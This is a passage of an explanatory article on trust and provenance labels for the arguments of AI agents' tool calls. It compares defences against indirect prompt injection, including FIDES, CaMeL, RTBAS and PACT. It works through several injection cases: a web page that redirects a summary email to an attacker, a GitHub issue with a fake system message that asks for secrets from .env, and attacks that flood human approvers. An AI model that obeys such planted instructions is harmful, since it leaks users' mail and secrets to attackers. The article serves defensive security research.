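# Trust requirements for the arguments of an AI agent's tool calls: recipients, message bodies and senders

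## Tool calls, arguments and trust labels

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a user, such as answering email, booking a hotel or editing files. It does this by running software functions called tools. The model only produces text, so it cannot run a tool itself. It can write a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with particular values. Each named input in the call is an argument. The program around the model, called the application, reads the call and decides whether to run the tool.

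A call to send an email might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "recipient": "boss@company.com",
    "body": "The page announces a new pricing plan, starting in May..."
  }
}
```

Email tools in real products usually take more arguments than this (a subject line, attachments, the sending account), but the recipient and the body are enough to show the problem. Although the application passes both to the same function as text strings, they serve very different purposes and can come from different sources: the user, a web page, a colleague's message, or the model's own wording. Security researchers disagree about how much trust the application should require of those sources before it runs the call, and whether the requirement should be the same for every argument.

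### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that such agents run. The application sends the model the conversation so far and a description of each available tool and its arguments. The model returns either a reply to the user or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the application runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a reply.

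The conversation is a list of messages, each with a role: *system* for the developer's standing instructions, *user* for the person's request, *assistant* for the model's output and *tool* for results. Before every query, the application joins these messages into one string, so the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of any web page the agent has fetched as a single sequence.

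*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the web page evil.com and email the summary to boss@company.com. In the first round, the model outputs a call to a page-fetching tool, with the page's address as the argument. The application fetches the page and adds its text to the conversation. In the second round, the model writes the summary and outputs the `send_email` call above. The application sends the email and adds a confirmation to the conversation. In the third round, the model writes a short reply to the user, and the loop ends.

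Suppose the page's author has planted an instruction in it to ignore the address the model was given and send the summary to attacker@evil.com. If the model follows that instruction, the second call has the same function name and possibly the same body, but a different recipient.

| Argument | Source in the normal run | Source in the hijacked run |
|---|---|---|
| recipient | the user's request | the web page |
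| body | the web page | the web page |

When a user asks an agent to email their boss a summary of a page, the message body has to come from the page, but the recipient must not. The user already chose the recipient, and whoever sets that argument decides where the user's mail goes. A bad body could mislead the boss or carry a malicious link, but it still reaches the person the user had in mind. Fan and colleagues call arguments like the recipient authority-bearing, because they decide whom or what a call reaches or what it executes, and distinguish them from arguments that only carry content.

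### Prompt injection

The planted line is a prompt injection, meaning text in material the agent reads that makes the agent act for the attacker. Researchers call this kind *indirect* because the attacker doesn't have to address the agent. In Costa and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can only tamper with data that tools return from untrusted sources and observe the effects of some tool calls. The attacker cannot alter the user's messages, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions or the model.

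*Information-flow control*, a post by Microsoft researchers for software developers, describes an attack on coding assistants connected to GitHub, the code-hosting service. The attacker opens an issue (a public comment thread) in a public repository, asking for information from a private one. An agent whose user has access to both repositories reads the issue, looks up the private information and posts it publicly. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, because the user is authorized to do everything the agent does.

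A language model doesn't reliably ignore instructions that arrive inside data, partly because it receives instructions and data in a single string. Older software can often avoid this problem. A well-written database program, for example, sends the query and the customer's input separately, so the input cannot turn into a command. A language model has no separate channel for data, so the markers that show where a tool result begins and ends are more text in the same sequence. The model learned in training to treat them as boundaries, and an attacker can try to break that learned behavior.

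Users often want the agent to act on what it reads. Costa and colleagues tested agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with attacks planted in the data. They found that many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it. A model that refused every instruction in a file could not do these tasks. The model would therefore have to judge which instructions the user would endorse, and it could get this wrong.

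Developers have tried to make injections less likely to succeed by training models to give priority to some roles over others, marking off untrusted text with special encodings, or running a classifier over it first. Costa and colleagues regard all of these as heuristics that offer no guarantee. In their tests, 152 injections succeeded against a plain agent loop on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 20 still succeeded when a defence first removed any tool the task didn't need. Fan and colleagues tested five models without any defence on AgentDojo and found lower success rates, between about 4% and 11% depending on the model. These models (GPT-4o-mini and four from the Qwen family) are old by now, and newer ones may well resist more. But an attacker who fails can rewrite the page and wait for the next visitor, so a low success rate for attacks is less reassuring than a low rate of accidents would be.

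An application can fall back on asking the user to approve every email, but Microsoft reports that this scales poorly and makes people less vigilant, besides removing most of the benefit of having an agent. The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes follow the wrong text, and to add a check outside the model that runs when the application decides whether to run the call.

### Trust labels

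To make that check, the application must record where each value in the call came from, which is called the value's provenance. It summarizes the provenance in a trust label (an "integrity label" in the security literature), which shows how much trust the value's sources deserve. The label depends on who could have influenced the value, not on whether the value is true. An accurate web page still gets a low label, because its author could have written anything. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in agents, makes the same distinction between material that influenced a decision and evidence that supports it.

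The simplest scheme has two levels, trusted and untrusted. The user's request is trusted and the text of evil.com is untrusted. Fan and colleagues use four, in a strict order:

| Level, highest first | What gets this label by default |
|---|---|
| Trusted constant | values that the agent's own framework generates |
| User | what the user typed |
| Tool output | structured results from internal tools |
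| External | web pages, emails, retrieved files, responses from outside services |

In this scheme, every incoming email starts with the lowest trust label, even one from the user's boss. Other schemes list the people who could have written a value, which allows finer distinctions.

Most values in a tool call are not straight copies of one source, so the scheme also needs a rule for combining labels. The rule is that a derived value takes the lowest trust of anything that went into it. If τ(v) stands for the trust level of a value v, and v derives from v₁ to vₙ, then

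τ(v) = min(τ(v₁), …, τ(vₙ)).

A single call can hold values with different labels. In the example, the body is a summary made from the user's instruction (user) and the text of the page (external), so it takes the lower label, external. Adding a sales figure from an internal tool would not change this, because external is also lower than tool output. Without the page, a body made from the instruction and the sales figure would be labelled tool output. The recipient keeps the label user if the application can establish that it came straight from the user's request.

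A message body that draws on nine trusted documents and one web page gets the web page's trust level, the lowest of the ten, rather than an average. An attacker needs only one planted sentence, and the nine trusted documents don't stop it from working. Ordinary processing can therefore lower a label or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Raising a label takes a deliberate step, called endorsement in the literature, such as the user's approval.

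Fan and colleagues store the list of sources next to the label, and when values combine, they merge the lists too. An internal tool that reformats web text may give its result the tool's default label, "tool output", which is too high for text from the web. The list of sources still includes the web fetch, so a later check can catch the error.

Costa and colleagues put untrusted above trusted in their two-level order, the reverse of Fan and colleagues, and take the higher of two labels where Fan and colleagues take the lower. The rule is the same in both cases, because the result is untrusted if either label is. Costa and colleagues' order follows the direction in which data can safely move, since trusted data can go into an untrusted place without harm.

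### Where the labels come from

The combining rule dates from 1976, when Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* assigned a security class to every object in a computer system, where an object can be as small as a single program variable. The paper defines which classes may flow into which, and an operator that gives the class of anything computed from several objects. That class depends only on the classes of the inputs, whatever the computation does with them. The classes form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two members have a single least member at or above both, so the operator always gives exactly one result. If each step is secure by itself, so is any sequence of steps. A check that looks at one call at a time can therefore cover an agent's whole run, even though nobody knows in advance which calls the agent will make.

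Denning also saw that information can flow without being copied. After the statement `if a = 0 then b := 0`, the value of b can reveal something about a, even if the assignment never ran. She called this an implicit flow. For example, a user might ask an agent to send the summary to the sales team if the page reports a price cut and to the legal team otherwise. Both addresses come from the user, but the page's content determines which one the agent uses. Costa and colleagues limit their formal secrecy guarantee to explicit flows. They argue that also covering implicit flows would come close to banning an agent from sending anything out once it has read anything secret.

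Denning's examples are about keeping confidential information out of unconfidential files. A year later, Kenneth Biba considered the opposite problem, who should be able to *change* information, in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. His example was a database of interstate transport routes. Many kinds of programs need to read it, so its secrecy level should be low, but military logistics in an emergency would depend on it, so it needs a high level of protection against tampering. Because a single level can't represent both requirements, Biba gave each object a separate integrity level.

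A trust label describes who could have influenced a value, and a confidentiality label describes who may read it. Agents need both because neither determines the other. Text from a public web search is public and untrusted, records from a company database are confidential and trusted, and a stranger's email to the user is private and untrusted. A text made from two documents takes the lower of their trust levels, and only people who could read both documents may read it.

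In the running example, the page is public, so a confidentiality rule allows anyone to receive the summary, and the hijacked email goes through. Only the trust label on the recipient shows that something is wrong. If the planted text had asked for the contents of the user's mailbox instead, a confidentiality rule could have stopped the email. As Costa and colleagues put it, such a rule doesn't prevent the injection, but it bounds the damage.

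The MITRE report's low-water mark policy covers a situation much like the agent's. Under this policy, a running program falls to the lowest integrity level of anything it has read. If a program s reads an object o, its new level is min(il(s), il(o)), where il is the integrity level, and from then on it may modify only objects at or below that level. Biba proved that under this policy no chain of reads and writes can carry information from one object to another of higher integrity. He also found that the policy had "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. A program could read one low-integrity file and lose the ability to write to objects it needed, and the only remedy was to restart it.

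Once an agent has read a web page, the page is part of the model's input. If the model then outputs boss@company.com as the recipient, nobody can show from outside which part of the input produced the address. Costa and colleagues' basic design therefore gives the model's output the lowest trust level of anything in the conversation so far, usually called the context label. When content from evil.com enters the conversation, the context label drops to the lowest level, and so does the label on the boss's address, even though the user typed that address exactly. The normal call and the hijacked call then have identical labels. To tell them apart, the application has to recover the address's real source, for instance by matching it against the user's request, as Fan and colleagues do, or keep the page away from the model that chooses the recipient.

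## The case for one trust requirement per call

A whole-call check makes one decision for the entire tool call from a single trust label, usually the context label. If that label is too low for the tool, the application blocks the normal call as well as the hijacked one, regardless of who chose the recipient.

The argument for this design is that a model writes the recipient and the body in one pass, a few characters at a time, and everything in its input can affect each piece. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, point out that any data in the model's history "could theoretically influence its next tool call". Once the text of evil.com is in the input, anyone who marks the recipient "user" and the body "external" is claiming more than they know. The application can find boss@company.com in the user's request, but that only shows two strings match. If the request mentions two people,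 the page may have determined which of them gets the email, and either address would match.

The page may also have influenced something that isn't an argument at all, namely whether the model calls the tool.

### Influence that leaves no text behind

Suppose a user tells an agent, "If any of this morning's emails is urgent, text my deputy 'Please come to the office'." A stranger sends an email containing the word "urgent", and the agent sends the text. The phone number and the message both came from the user, so labels on those two arguments would not reveal that the stranger caused the agent to send the text.

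This is an implicit flow in Denning's sense, and *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls it implicit control influence. Costa and colleagues describe a milder case, in which the user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The date and guests come from the email, but even if the user had fixed both in advance, the email would still determine whether the agent created an event.

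Cai and colleagues' example attack is less clear-cut. A poisoned search result tells the agent to submit its findings to an outside address before doing anything else, and the agent calls an upload tool instead of running code as it normally would. They describe such attacks as leaving "no data footprint", but the attacker's web address appears word for word in the upload call, so a check on that argument could catch it. The "urgent" email is harder to catch because there is nothing to match.

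To detect this kind of influence, their system, NeuroTaint, replaces the suspect text with something neutral and tests whether the agent would still have made the call. It works offline from the logs, so it can explain an attack but not stop one. On 400 scenarios the team built, NeuroTaint scored 0.93 on F1, a measure that counts both missed and false detections, against 0.52 for a baseline modelled on Costa and colleagues' work. That baseline looked for known paths from one tool to another and missed the upload. A context label would have been enough to block the upload, because the search result was untrusted and the model had read it.

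With a whole-call check, the application assumes that the page influenced the call, so it doesn't have to establish this. But the assumption only helps with calls that the model makes. If planted text leads the model not to alert the deputy, the application has no call to check.

### One label for every argument

Costa and colleagues give the design in its plainest form. They call the part of the application that handles each new message the planner, and their basic planner with label tracking works like this:

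1. The planner stores the conversation together with one label for all of it. The user's request and the developer's instructions normally start out trusted.
2. When a message arrives, the planner adds it and combines its label with the stored one.
3. When the model answers a query, its output takes the label of everything in the query.
4. If the output is a tool call, the planner copies that label onto the choice of tool and onto every argument.
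5. The application checks the labelled call against a policy. If the call passes, the application runs it and gives the result a label that combines those of the call, its arguments and any data the tool read.

In symbols, a call to tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ has a label ℓ_f on the choice of tool and labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ on the arguments. The policy lets a consequential call run only if

ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = trusted,

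where ⊔ combines labels and gives "untrusted" if any of them is untrusted. "Consequential" covers actions such as sending email or moving money, and the developer decides which tools count. In the basic planner all these labels are copies of one context label, so the formula comes down to asking whether the context is trusted. The label on the choice of tool, ℓ_f, deals with the "urgent" email. Even if every argument were trusted, the decision to call the tool would not be.

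In the running example, the context is already untrusted when the model writes its `send_email` call, so the application blocks the call. It would block the hijacked call to attacker@evil.com for the same reason, so the attack fails, but the user doesn't get the email they asked for. If the user replies "then just tell my boss I'll be late", the application blocks that email too, because the page is still in the conversation.

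Fan and colleagues object that this collapses cases that differ into a single decision to allow or block. Costa and colleagues' own figures show how much it can cost. They measured utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attacker present:

| Tasks | Basic planner, no check | Basic planner with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% |
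| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% |

A stronger model barely helps where the check most reduces task completion, because the labels block calls the tasks need, however well the model reasons. With OpenAI's o1 and the check on, the agent completed 37.5% of the banking tasks and 17.1% of the Slack tasks.

The strict rule would cause at least this much loss, because the tested policy was looser for some tools. It let `send_email` run in an untrusted context if every recipient was allowed to read the message's content and the message contained no untrusted link. Travel shows no loss because many of its tasks used tools with similar exceptions. But the exception weakens the protection. The policy would let the agent send attacker@evil.com a summary of evil.com with no link in it, because anyone may read that site's text.

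Costa and colleagues report that the check reduced successful attacks on the basic planner from 152 to none. AgentDojo's own scoring still counted about 20. The team read these and excluded them because the policy had stopped the call or permitted the action, or because the attack only changed the wording of some text. "None" therefore means that no attack broke the policy, so a developer who relies on the figure has to agree with the policy.

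### Blanking out what the call doesn't need

RTBAS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, keeps the single label per call but tries to stop it from falling unnecessarily. It stores a label with each message in the conversation, or with parts of a message. Before the model writes its next call, a component called the dependency screener selects the messages that matter for that step. The application combines their labels and blanks out every message whose label is more restrictive than the combined label. The model then writes the call from what is left. If the tool requires more trust than the combined label provides, the application stops and asks the user.

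When a user has read a summary of evil.com and now wants to email their boss that they'll be late, the screener should find the page irrelevant. RTBAS then blanks out the page and the summary, the label stays trusted, and the email goes out without asking the user to confirm. If the user wants the summary *in* the email, the page is relevant, so the model has to see it and the whole call becomes untrusted, including the boss's address. RTBAS narrows the context that determines the label, but it still gives every argument in the call the same label.

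Zhong and colleagues tried two screeners. One is a second language model that judges which parts of the conversation matter. The other is a small trained network that uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affected the output. Both make mistakes (the network was right 81% of the time on test data), but the blanking limits the harm. If the screener wrongly discards an untrusted page, the model never sees it, so the task may fail but the injection can't work. If it wrongly keeps the page, the user gets a needless prompt.

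On AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. The team mentions one case that its labels could not catch, where text marked as the user's own contained a possible injection. Without attacks, utility fell by 10% with the model as screener and by 7.4% with the network. Under attack, it fell by less than 1% with the model and by 3% with the network. The losses were smaller under attack partly because attacks also make the undefended agent used for comparison fail some tasks. Screening roughly doubled the running time and model fees on the banking tasks.

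The agent did much worse on the Slack tasks, completing only 22% with the model as screener and 33% with the network. The rates were low because many of these tasks involve reading an outside website and acting on it, and no screener can mark that website as irrelevant. Zhong and colleagues consider such tasks inherently unsafe and think the user should confirm them. Their test had no simulated user to do so, and the application skipped every call that violated the policy, so an agent with a cooperative user would probably complete more.

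### The rule in Microsoft's Agent Framework

In May 2026, Microsoft released an experimental whole-call check in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. A developer can set the `accepts_untrusted` property to false on any tool. According to Microsoft's documentation, the framework then blocks that tool if anything the model has read so far in the run was untrusted. GitHub's command-line coding assistant has a similar experimental mode. Microsoft says the assistant keeps one context label, updates it after every tool result and attaches it to every call.

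Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains the feature with an agent that sorts incoming issues on GitHub. The agent has four tools:

| Tool | Labels and limits in the example |
|---|---|
| `read_issue` | runs in any context; its result is untrusted |
| `read_file` | no limit; its result is trusted but private |
| `write_file` | doesn't run in an untrusted context |
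| `post_comment` | doesn't run in a private context |

An attacker opens an issue that looks like an ordinary report of a failed build on macOS but ends with a fake system message. The message claims that the user has authorized access to the repository's secrets. It tells the agent to read `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords, and post the contents as a comment.

The agent calls `read_issue`, and the context becomes untrusted. (The example turns off a default option that would hide the issue's text from the main model.) Suppose the model follows the planted message and calls `read_file` on `.env`. The framework allows this, but the file is private, so the context is now both untrusted and private. When the model calls `post_comment` with the secret in the body, the framework blocks the call because the context is private. If the model had instead followed a planted instruction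 to overwrite a configuration file, the framework would have blocked `write_file` because the context is untrusted.

So the confidentiality limit stops the main attack, and the trust rule matters only for the variant with `write_file`. According to the post, the framework refuses to run `post_comment` while any untrusted content is in scope, but the post's code sets no such rule for that tool. With the code as printed, an attacker who doesn't want secrets could still get the agent to publish a comment in the attacker's words. A developer could prevent this by setting `accepts_untrusted` to false on `post_comment` as well. But replying to issues is much of the agent's job, and it would then need approval to reply to any issue it had read.

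The framework limits `write_file` by comparing the tool's setting with the context label, although the post describes the limit as if it depended on where the path and the body came from. If a maintainer has the agent read an untrusted issue and then dictates a file name and a corrected line, the framework blocks the write even though both values came from the maintainer. Microsoft lists among the current limitations that once an untrusted issue enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops it.

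### Asking the user to approve

The usual reply to these drawbacks is that the application can ask the user to approve the call. RTBAS does this whenever a call violates its policy, and Agent Framework has a setting that replaces a block with an approval request showing the tool and the label that caused the block. The user who wanted the summary sent to their boss approves the request, and the application sends the email. A whole-call check also interrupts the user less often than confirming every call, since it requires approval only when a call to a consequential tool involves untrusted content.

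Zhong and colleagues have some evidence that asking selectively reduces needless prompts. In 37 test tasks they wrote by hand, asking every time produced a needless prompt in 11 tasks, while RTBAS did so in 3 or 6 tasks, depending on the screener. The test was small and covered leaks of private data rather than untrusted text.

An agent that works with email or the web reads untrusted text in nearly every run, so the savings there may be small. In Costa and colleagues' banking and Slack tests, the check lowered utility by more than 60 percentage points even with no attacker. If the application had asked the user to approve calls instead of blocking them, it would presumably have asked at least once in most of those tasks, and the right answer would have been "yes" each time.

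People who see many approval requests seem to look at them less carefully. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points. That alone could mean they had learned which changes were safe, but they also wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Reviewing code takes longer than answering a pop-up, so these figures don't apply directly to pop-ups. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined a more similar situation, using 290 reports on agents and users' files. In 80 of the reports, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

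An attacker can exploit this. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) flooded a simulated approver with requests, and the attack succeeded every time when nothing limited the number of prompts. With limits, it still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials for most of the designs tested. In a separate simulation of fatigue, cutting the number of prompts helped only if the remaining ones were about the actions that mattered. Both results depend on how the paper modelled a tired human.

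Developers can avoid some permission prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where its commands can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut the prompts in its coding agent by 84%. Sandboxing doesn't help with the summary email, which has to leave the sandbox to be useful.

The approval request for that email also gives the user little help. The normal call and the hijacked call have the same label, so the user gets the same explanation for both: the agent wants to use `send_email`, and the context contains untrusted content. Only the address is different, and the user has to notice it, perhaps after approving a dozen harmless emails.

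## The case for a separate requirement for each argument

An argument-level check compares each argument's label with its required trust, the lowest label that argument accepts. For the summary email, a developer would require the recipient to come from the user but accept a body from any source. The application could then send the normal email without asking for approval and block the hijacked one, so nobody would have to notice a changed address in an approval request.

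This only works if the two arguments can have different labels, which a whole-call design rules out because every argument takes the context label. Researchers have found two ways to allow different labels. FIDES and CaMeL, both from 2025, keep the page away from the model that writes the call. PACT, from 2026, lets the model read the page and afterwards traces where each value came from.

### Passing the page by reference

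FIDES extends Costa and colleagues' basic planner with a memory outside the conversation, where it can store text under a variable name. In the running example, it would work like this:

1. The model calls the page-fetching tool. It has read only the user's request and the developer's instructions, so the context is trusted.
2. The page arrives with an untrusted label. Adding it to the conversation would lower the context label, so the planner stores the page in memory and adds only a name, such as `#fetch_page_0`.
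3. The model calls a tool named `query_llm` with an instruction to summarize and the name of the variable. This tool passes the page to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return text.
4. The planner stores the summary as `#query_llm_0`. The summary derives from the page, so it is untrusted too.
5. The model calls `send_email` with boss@company.com as the recipient and `#query_llm_0` as the body.
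6. Before the policy check, the planner replaces the name with the stored summary and its label.

In the resulting call, the choice of tool and the recipient are trusted and the body is untrusted. For a tool `send_message(recipient, message)`, Costa and colleagues describe a policy that requires the first two to be trusted but lets the message depend on something like a web search. In symbols, the condition is

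ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ_recipient = trusted,

whereas the whole-call rule combined the labels of all the arguments.

The planted line can't change the recipient here, because the model that chooses the recipient never receives it. Only the quarantined model reads the line, and that model can't call any tools. The line can still cause it to write a bad summary. Costa and colleagues mention an email with an instruction to return an empty summary. A developer could prevent this by also requiring a trusted body, but then the application would block the summary email again.

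This design also avoids the problem that motivates RTBAS, which is that any data in the model's history could influence its next call. The page was never in that history, so it couldn't have influenced the choice of recipient even if the user's request had named two people.

FIDES hides only what would lower the context label. If a banking tool returns a list of transactions with trusted dates and amounts but untrusted descriptions, the model sees the dates and amounts, with variable names in place of the descriptions.

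### Yes-or-no answers

Some tasks require the model to know something about the hidden text. If the user wants a calendar event created only when one of three emails asks for a meeting, the model has to learn whether any of them does. It can call an `inspect` tool that brings a variable's contents into the conversation, but then the context becomes untrusted and the model reads whatever the sender planted.

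Costa and colleagues propose limiting what the model can learn. The model asks the quarantined model a question and specifies the type of the answer, such as yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. The application enforces the type with constrained decoding, a technique that lets a model generate only text in a given format. The label then records the type along with the trust level. The types have an order of their own, by how much information they can carry:

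bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string.

A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice among three items carries about 1.6 bits. Neither is large enough to contain an instruction or an email address, so a policy could accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted string. In the calendar task, the model first gets a yes or no on whether any email contains a meeting request, and reads it. If the answer is yes, the model has the quarantined model extract the date, time and guests into a variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

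The sender still decides whether the agent creates an event, but the policy allows this influence because it is so small. The rule for combining labels doesn't add up the bits, however. Combining the labels of fifty yes-or-no answers still gives a label of type bool, although fifty answers are enough to spell out a short address. A developer who accepts such answers would also need to limit how many the model may inspect. The guests in this example come straight from an untrusted email, so the call would fail if the developer required trusted guests.

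### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of the AgentDojo tests because they found that most of the tasks didn't need them. They ran the tests with GPT-4o and o1, both from 2024. The table compares utility for the basic planner and FIDES, with the policy check on and no attacker present. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the sequence of tool calls doesn't depend on what the agent reads. These are the tasks that FIDES should ideally be able to complete under its policies.

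| Tasks | Basic, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | Basic, o1 | FIDES, o1 | Steps don't depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 37.0% | 59.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% | 95.0% |
| Travel | 73.0% | 41.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 90.0% |
| Banking | 37.5% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 20.0% | 47.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

FIDES gained an average of 8 percentage points across the four groups with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. A better model helped FIDES much more than it helped the basic planner, because FIDES depends on the model using variables correctly. GPT-4o sometimes mixed up variable names. In one Slack task, it fetched the list of channels even though the user had named the channel, which lowered the context label unnecessarily.

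With o1, FIDES completed about as many banking and Slack tasks as the limit in the last column. In most of the remaining tasks in those groups, the agent has to read something and act on it, so a better model is unlikely to help. There is more room for improvement on the office and travel tasks.

With GPT-4o and the check on, no attack broke the policy. With the check off, 21 attacks succeeded because the model could still inspect a variable and follow instructions it found there. Against the basic planner, 152 succeeded. Hiding the text therefore prevented most of the attacks, and the policy check stopped the rest.

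A model that can't read the data may also guess. One banking task is to find the price of a New Year's gift. A simpler version of the planner, without the quarantined model, couldn't read the payment descriptions, so it picked the only payment dated January 1. The answer was right, and the benchmark counted it as a success.

### CaMeL writes the whole plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates the two models more strictly. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a complete plan in a restricted form of Python before the agent has fetched anything. For the running example, the plan might be:

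```python
page = fetch_page("evil.com")
summary = query_ai_assistant(f"Summarize: {page}", str)
send_email(recipient="boss@company.com", body=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan line by line. The second line calls the quarantined model and stores its answer in a variable. A planted instruction can change that answer, but it can't add a line to the plan or alter the address in the third line.

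The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with who may read it. These tags are called capabilities. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their capabilities, and allows or denies the call. CaMeL's policy for `update_password` checks only the password argument, and allows the call only if the password comes from a trusted source.

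Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL with a program that checks the plan before any of it runs. One of their rules forbids running a direct-message tool with an untrusted recipient but places no condition on the message. They apply the rule to a plan that reads a channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address there, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. The checker rejects the plan because the recipient comes from the quarantined model, and returns it to the privileged model for repair.

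*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal agent model that can represent CaMeL's capabilities, gives an example of the opposite rule. The recipient's address comes from an untrusted email, and the policy allows the call after checking that the subject and body are trusted. Either rule can make sense. For example, if the user asks the agent to send a fixed reply to whoever wrote in, the address has to come from the email. Checking each argument separately lets a developer write either rule, but someone still has to decide which one suits the tool.

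In a test by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model and no attacks. It blocked 26 plans, and another 22 ran without doing what the user wanted. It completed the largest share of office tasks (28 of 40) and the smallest share of Slack tasks (6 of 21). *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested CaMeL on a different benchmark, using DeepSeek V3.1 and attacks that alter the user's task instead of replacing it. The agent completed fewer than one task in ten, with or without an attack. No single type of attack succeeded more than 4.4% of the time, but an agent that completes so few tasks is also hard to misuse.

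### PACT's roles and contracts

PACT, short for Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts, is the system that Fan and colleagues propose in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*. It works alongside an ordinary agent loop in which the model reads everything. The central idea is that an argument's required trust should follow from what the argument does, which PACT records as one of six roles:

| Role | Examples | Default required trust |
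|---|---|---|
| Target | recipients, web addresses, file paths, accounts | user |
| Command | shell commands, queries that change data | user or trusted constant, depending on the tool |
| Credential | passwords, access keys | trusted constant |
| Content | message bodies, summaries, reports | external |
| Selector | IDs, filters, search handles | depends on the tool |
| Control | settings such as "overwrite" | a conservative default |

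These defaults need some adjusting. PACT ranks a trusted constant above the user, so a password the user typed would fail the default for credentials, whereas CaMeL's policy would accept it. The same argument name can also call for different roles in different tools, since a `query` argument may be harmless search text in one tool and an instruction to delete records in another.

Each tool has a contract with one entry per argument. An entry gives the argument's name and role, and then

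- τ_min, the required trust,
- F, a set of forbidden sources,
- R, a set of obligations, which are conditions that must be met before the call runs,
- D, the procedures that may grant an exception.

Every value in the run has a tag with three parts: its sources O, its trust level τ and any unmet obligations B. When values combine, PACT merges their tags:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩.

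Obligations accumulate in the same way as sources. Before a tool runs, PACT makes three checks on each argument value v:

1. τ(v) ≥ τ_min, so the value is trusted enough.
2. O(v) ∩ F = ∅, so none of its sources is forbidden.
3. B(v) ∪ R ⊆ Discharged, so every obligation has been met.

If any argument fails a check, PACT blocks the call unless the contract allows an exception. In that case, an approved procedure, such as confirmation, issues a certificate that covers one failed check and only certain roles. For example, a certificate that lets a value serve as a recipient doesn't let it serve as a shell command. The value keeps its original sources, and its new trust level has a cap.

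For the summary email, the contract requires "user" for the recipient and "external" for the body:

| Argument | Required trust | Normal call | Hijacked call |
|---|---|---|---|
| recipient | user | user: passes | external: fails |
| body | external | external: passes | external: passes |

PACT sends the first email and blocks the second. The second check is for cases such as web text that an internal tool has reformatted, where the trust level may be too high but the sources still include the web fetch.

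The label "user" in PACT is a weaker guarantee than "trusted" in FIDES, because the model had already read the page when it wrote the address. If the user's request names two people, the page could still influence which of them gets the email. If PACT can't establish where a recipient came from, it treats the recipient as untrusted. *ToolFence* (2026) similarly refuses an authority-bearing argument if the model generated its value.

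PACT also has no counterpart to ℓ_f, the label on the choice of tool. Fan and colleagues exclude attacks in which the model picks a dangerous tool and fills its arguments with trusted values. PACT would therefore let a stranger's "urgent" email trigger the text to the deputy. FIDES would block the text if the model had inspected the email, unless the policy made an exception for a typed answer.

### Why one label per call can't separate the two emails

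Fan and colleagues prove that a check with a single label per call must get one of the two emails wrong. The label for a whole call is the lowest of its arguments' labels, which is the same for the normal email and the hijacked one:

min(user, external) = external = min(external, external).

Both emails use the same tool and have the same overall label, so the check receives the same input for each and has to return the same result. If it blocks them, the user loses the summary they asked for, and if it allows them, the attacker gets the mail. A different threshold can't help, because combining the labels removed the difference between the two emails.

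Checking the arguments one at a time also doesn't help unless the required trust differs between them. With a single threshold, all the labels reach it exactly when the lowest one does, so the result is the same as for the whole-call check.

The proof covers checks that use only the tool and one label. A check that also compared the recipient with a list of the user's colleagues could tell the emails apart without argument labels, and an application could also ask the user. The proof also assumes that the labels are correct. Zhong and colleagues would argue that once the model has read the page, labelling the recipient "user" is unjustified. If every argument in both emails is labelled external, an argument-level check can't tell them apart either. The proof therefore supports PACT only to the extent that PACT's labels are right. It fits FIDES and CaMeL better, since their main model never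 reads the page.

### The evidence for PACT

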